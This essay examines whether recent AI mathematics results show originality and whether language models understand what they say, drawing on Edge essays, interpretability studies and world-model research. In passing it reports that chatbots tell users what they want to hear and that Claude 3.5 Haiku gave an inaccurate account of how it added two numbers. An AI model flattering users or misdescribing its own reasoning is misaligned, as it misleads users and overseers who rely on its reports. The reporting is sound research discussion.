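Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, wrote for Edge that most recent advances in AI had reproduced human knowledge, not extended it. Extending it usually takes experiments, but in mathematics and some parts of physics pure reasoning can be enough. Mathematics is also a good place to look for originality because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how readers feel about its author.

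Someone still has to check that a result is new. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone updating the record. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. Bloom pointed out that the model had found them in published papers. This was useful, but it was the kind of very fast database search that Croak described.

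In May 2026, however, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. Many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result so far, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat sheet.

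On a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Erdős saw that a finer grid does better. If the spacing is 1/5, each point away from the edge has twelve partners at distance 1. Four of them are five steps away along the rows and columns. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which is also a distance of exactly 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². With more points and a carefully chosen spacing, the number of partners per point keeps rising, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More precisely, he conjectured that for any fixed power above 1, such as n to the power 1.01, the number of pairs at distance 1 among n points stays below that power of n once n is large enough.

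The counterexample shows that this is false. For some fixed exponent above 1, suitable arrangements reach n raised to that exponent for arbitrarily large n. Nobody had published such an arrangement in eighty years, so the model could not have looked it up. Even if it recombined known ideas, Schich would point out that mathematicians do that too.

According to Fortune (2026), an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, in July, and others had verified the result by the next morning. In August OpenAI presented results on ten more problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all the solutions would cost about $2,000 at its usual prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

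On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. In *Mathslopapocalypse*, Grossman (2026) notes that the company withdrew three and revised 14 more within a day, and contrasts this mass release with the way mathematicians usually work, in small groups that talk a great deal. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

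On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Rotating a ball leaves one line, its axis, in place. The problem asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, similarly maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The paper constructs a transformation for which no such part exists. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. Per Enflo had built such a transformation in the 1970s, but on a more general kind of space with less restrictive geometry.

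The unit distance and invariant subspace results are both counterexamples, but djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, found no evidence that machines are mainly good at finding counterexamples and less good at proving general statements. Among the 300 open problems that papers mention most, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the past decade. Of the top 100 problems, 32 were resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. A ranking by mentions favours well-known problems, and people gave the machines a lot of help with some of these. Even so, these results make it hard to still call originality undemonstrated, as Benford did.

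### Choosing what to work on

People had already posed almost all of these problems. Asking a question that keeps mathematicians busy for eighty years is also creative work, and Erdős did it hundreds of times. People also chose which problems to give to the machines. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

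Some mathematicians now see this as their part of the job. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to the question "What will happen to mathematics?" because it makes mathematicians spectators, and wants them to decide what they want to happen. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, starts from the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. On that view, a correct proof is only part of what people value. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, says AI can often do in minutes what would have taken him hours. He estimates that it makes him only about 50% more productive, because he still has to think of theorems, reorganise the material and understand it, and AI is still bad at some of this.

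Tests of ordinary research work have had similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

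Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, and its own staff wrote the standard. But the contrast with mathematics makes sense. An open problem has a clear statement and a strict test of success, while someone planning a project has to judge which questions are interesting, and a model that overrates its own first draft will do that badly. So Kreye's scientist has kept the job for now, though perhaps not for the reason Kreye had in mind. He expected "outstanding talent" to be safe and mid-level office workers to fall behind, but proving famous theorems takes as much talent as almost anything people do.

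Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, set a stricter condition in her Edge essay. She would start to be hopeful when a machine remembered a fact in a way that was "spontaneous and untriggered", and when it used an idea that came from connecting facts beyond its training examples. The mathematics meets the second requirement fairly well. The first is harder to judge, because a language model does nothing until somebody runs it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to do the most impressive thing it could. The model chose the project, but Mollick prompted it to do one.

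This doesn't obviously count against the work. Michelangelo painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling because a pope told him to, and people don't think it less original for that. If Croak meant that machines can't produce anything new, the mathematics refutes him. He is still mostly right if he meant that they don't start anything of their own accord, but that is a claim about their motives, not their creative ability.

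Benford wrote that a machine would impress him if it worked out how general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, fits with quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the smallest scales. He added that he would not fear such a machine and had some good questions for it. The problem is still open. The nearest thing to progress on it is Mowshowitz's report that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. A machine might well propose a consistent theory before long, and physicists already have several candidates, such as string theory. But Dietterich's point about experiments applies here. Physicists expect the two theories to clash most directly at energies around a million billion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider can reach, so choosing the right candidate may take evidence that neither people nor machines can get by thinking alone.

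## Do language models understand what they say?

Several of the 2015 essays argued that a machine could produce correct sentences, or even correct proofs, without understanding them. Whether the essays were right depends on their premises and partly on what researchers have found inside the models.

### Do words need a link to the world?

Tecumseh Fitch, a cognitive biologist at the University of Vienna, gave Edge the most detailed argument. It concerns intentionality, the philosophers' word for the property of being about something, as a thought about rain is about rain. It goes roughly like this:

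1. Living cells rearrange their own molecules in response to events. An amoeba does so when it engulfs a bacterium, and a neuron when it grows new connections.
2. In a brain, these changes link thoughts to actions and actions back to perception, which gives thoughts a causal connection of their own to the world.
3. A silicon chip is rigid and can't change its form in this way.
4. Without such a connection, symbols mean something only because a person interprets them.

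Fitch concluded that machines understand only to the extent that their makers and programmers do. He inferred from the rigidity of chips that the symbols in them lack a connection to the world, which is doubtful. Chips keep their shape, but training changes huge numbers of the electrical charges in them in response to text. Fitch doesn't explain why a change of shape can connect a symbol to the world when a change of charge can't. His argument is stronger for models in use, because developers usually freeze the parameters after training, so a conversation makes no lasting change to the network.

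The philosopher John Searle had reached a similar conclusion in 1980 with his Chinese room. He imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer also just follows rules for manipulating symbols, so Searle argued that running a program can't be enough for understanding. The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. The dispute has lasted over forty years, perhaps because it rests on intuitions about a rulebook far too big for anyone to memorise.

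Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, didn't think biology was special. He argued that nothing would count as having human-level intelligence without language, that the chief use of language is to talk about the world, and that people mainly use it to discuss things they can all perceive, such as a tool or a piece of wood. He concluded that human-level intelligence requires awareness of the world, though he allowed that a machine without a body could have this awareness if it had suitable sensors. His argument is a problem for a model that has processed only text. It applies less clearly to current models that take in images and sound, though processing a photograph is still very different from looking at a piece of wood with somebody.

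In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar idea to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one speaker. The octopus handles small talk well, but when the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has nothing useful to send. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes Bender and Koller's conclusion that exposure to linguistic form alone provides no access to meaning, which they took to be the relation between expressions and the intentions behind them.

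Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got useless replies. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the story's prediction has failed, although these chatbots have the advantage of training on far more than two people's messages. The story's definition still stands, because good advice doesn't show that a model intends anything.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that meaning comes largely from a concept's relations to other concepts. People understand "checkmate" if they know how it connects with kings, threats and losing, and they understand "unicorn" without ever seeing one. This view contradicts the premise, shared by Fitch and Shanahan, that language must be tied to the world to mean anything. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) similarly says that "grounded meaning" is something particular theories require,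 and that models succeed by learning relations among words.

An old objection is that the same relations among words can fit more than one world. If a text swapped "left" and "right" throughout, nearly all of those relations would stay the same, and a reader who had only the text could hardly tell.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen gave a different reply that also addresses this objection. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had learned it from a community in which some people could tell the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for a language model too, since its training text comes from the same community. They accept that words need a link to the world, but deny that each user needs their own. Fitch could agree with much of this, because he also thought that machines get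 their meanings from people. But Putnam got the meaning of "elm" from other people too, so borrowing a meaning can't by itself rule out understanding. It is still unclear whether a model belongs to the community in the right way. People who learn a word normally intend to use it as others do, which brings back Bender and Koller's question about intentions.

### Feelings, sums and commitments

Neither reply answers David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, who argued that the mind covers a spectrum from thinking about things to feeling, and that nothing can properly think without the whole spectrum. He held that happiness is a physical state of a person, just as "french fried" is a physical state of a potato, and that computers can produce neither state because they produce only information.

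Gelernter's comparison assumes what he needed to prove. A computer can't fry a potato, but it can add, and its sums are real sums. People who disagree about machine minds disagree about whether happiness is more like frying or adding. Like the software designer Kai Krause, Gelernter conceded in advance much of what language models now do. He granted that computers can imitate important aspects of thinking about things.

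Matthew Lieberman, a psychologist at UCLA, separated the two issues more carefully. He described thinking seen from outside as turning inputs into useful outputs, which Pascal's mechanical calculator did in the 1640s and kidneys also do. But thinking is also an experience for whoever is doing it, and Lieberman was "not terribly confident" that people would ever build a machine that had that experience. Language models have added little evidence on this. When a model writes that it enjoys poetry, it may be imitating the many people who wrote the same in its training text.

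Bart Kosko wrote that machines don't think, because they "approximate functions". A language model does approximate a function, since it turns a passage into a list of probabilities for the next word. But his conclusion follows only if nothing that approximates a function can think, and he gave no argument for that. One could describe a brain the same way, as turning signals from the senses into signals to the muscles.

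The linguist Nick Enfield told Edge that people cooperate by committing themselves to shared goals and a shared stake in the result, whereas machines only comply. He added that a computer working out your tax return doesn't wonder whether its answer is the one you want to hear. Developers now train chatbots on human ratings, and the chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, which is not entirely an improvement. Enfield's main premise holds up better, since a chatbot can help to plan a business but loses nothing if the business fails.

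### Performance and competence

Brooks (2015), a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* that people overestimate programs by judging them as they would judge a person. Someone who can label a photograph "baby with a stuffed toy" can usually also say where the baby is and how to pick it up, so people assume that a program that produces the label can too. Brooks noted that the programs of the time could locate the baby only roughly, and might label a grotesque collage of baby parts "baby". Chess programs beat every human player but couldn't explain why one kind of move was better than another.

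Current models can usually describe such a collage, and they can discuss chess strategy at length. But it is still a mistake to infer from a model's success at one task that it will succeed at others. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people predicted a model's success on other questions after seeing it answer one. They found that when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the tasks people chose to give it, because its successes made them too confident.

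Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist then at Berkeley, warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that "thinking like I do" is the only kind of thinking. Psychologists had learned a lot about infants, animals and other cultures by giving up that idea, and she thought the same might apply to machines. She also warned against taking the computers of the day as the standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a practical example. Researchers often give people instructions and practice trials but test models without either. A model may also fail to answer in the required format even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

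### What researchers have found inside the models

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Mullainathan, an economist, wrote in 2015 that people had, perhaps for the first time, built machines they did not understand. Programmers knew each step but not how billions of steps added up to a decision. Kleinberg and Mullainathan warned that such machines worked well only in a "comfort zone" that was hard to describe and easy to leave. Researchers have since learned to see a little of what happens inside them.

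In an early success published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, with no other information about the board or the rules. They then trained a second, much smaller network that could read the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a flipped disc, the transformer switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. So it was using a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged.

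In March 2025 Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and the model ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. The model also used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, which fits Piantadosi and Hill's idea that concepts are defined by their roles. When it added 36 and 59, it estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. But when asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which it had not used. The researchers' tracing method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

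*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Vafa, Chen and colleagues including Kleinberg and Mullainathan, tested whether a transformer could learn the map of Manhattan from taxi directions alone. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east". One model learned from shortest routes and another from random routes. Both almost always chose legal turns, and the first found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

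The researchers then checked whether the models allowed the same continuations after different routes to the same corner, as they should when the destination is also the same. The random-wandering model did so only about half the time, and the shortest-route model about a tenth of the time. When the researchers drew the street map implied by the random-wandering model's directions, it contained impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors didn't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions gave a much better map.

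This matters when the model has to take detours. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. This is close to what Kleinberg and Mullainathan meant by leaving the comfort zone. The random-wandering model handled detours much better, and still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three-quarters of its turns were detours.

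Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-wandering model after all. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the model's internal activity when the taxi was there. They also changed the taxi's position in the model's internal activity without changing the directions. The model then chose the right move from the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with none when they left the internal activity unchanged.

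The model failed mostly because it lost track of its location on the map. It represents thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and on long, unusual routes the signal for the true location weakens until the signal for another intersection can exceed it. Strengthening the correct signal raised success on one detour test from 63% to 72%. But the shortest-route model, which was best at finding short routes, had a far worse map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of its intersections, so the original verdict stands for that model. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a more consistent map from the same kind of data when a model also learns to predict its own next internal state.

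### Potemkin understanding

Mullainathan and Vafa also worked on a test closer to ordinary language, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025). The paper argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. If models misunderstand in ways that people never do, they can pass the exam without understanding the concept. The title refers to Potemkin villages, fake settlements built to impress visitors.

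Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed about 40% of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. When asked to recognise examples, they were wrong about 28% of the time (reported as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing). In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that they didn't.

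*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects with good reason that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group and that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The post also halves all the failure rates to undo the study's doubling, but the rates for producing and editing examples hadn't been doubled. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in a simple problem about cause and effect tripped up people and 46 models in similar ways, which is some evidence that human and machine errors overlap.

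Another test asked models to judge their own examples. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its own examples 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. But o3-mini still did badly when grading its own answers to new questions. Such questions can be hard even for people who understand the concept, and many people who know what a second cousin is would struggle with one that Claude wrote. After correctly identifying second cousins, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", but did not accept that answer when grading it.

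Work from 2026 suggests that there is still a gap between stating an idea and using it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) used short stories, such as one in which a shopper picks up a can without knowing that the crisps inside are mouldy. A Llama model identified what the characters knew 99.4% of the time, but used this correctly to predict or judge their behaviour only 27.5% of the time. Different prompts narrowed the gap, and on another set of stories there was hardly any. Greater consistency doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes, presumably because a model can apply a wrong idea very consistently.

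### The dispute in 2026

Shanahan stayed close to his 2015 position when language models arrived. In 2022 he wrote that someone who asks a bare model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next in human text. He wanted anyone who says such a model "knows" the answer to remember this. A year later he and two colleagues proposed treating a chatbot as playing a character, so that people could describe the character in ordinary psychological terms without attributing its beliefs to the network.

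Brooks also kept his distinction, saying in 2023 that language models are good at producing what an answer should sound like, which is different from what it should be. That described many of GPT-4's mistakes reasonably well, but it is hard to apply to the computer-checked proofs of 2026.

Lombrozo, however, argued in 2024 that both people and machines can learn by thinking, for example by explaining something to themselves or drawing an analogy. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses the differences. People check their reasoning partly with separate mental processes, and perception and other people keep correcting them. A model that learns from its own output has to check that output with the same network that produced it, and its mistakes can build up.

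Few of the recent writers defend a simple yes or no. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says it is too early to rule out that models understand, since failing some tasks doesn't prove that an ability is missing altogether. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) finds structures inside models that perform some of the functions of human understanding, but describes them as a "motley mix of mechanisms". The answer depends largely on what people use the word "understanding" for. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that they use it to identify whom to trust and learn from, and that understanding a subject means having a mental model that reflects its structure. By that definition, the random-wandering taxi model understands Manhattan's streets fairly well and the shortest-route model doesn't, despite giving better directions, though Gelernter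 would say that neither understands anything.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position that is probably the easiest to defend on current evidence. It argues that models have substantial "functional understanding" in bounded domains but lack the body, the lasting internal state and the continual learning that human-like understanding would need. The objection about continual learning is close to Fitch's point about neurons, but it doesn't depend on living cells. Engineers could try to build continual learning in silicon, which Fitch thought impossible in principle.
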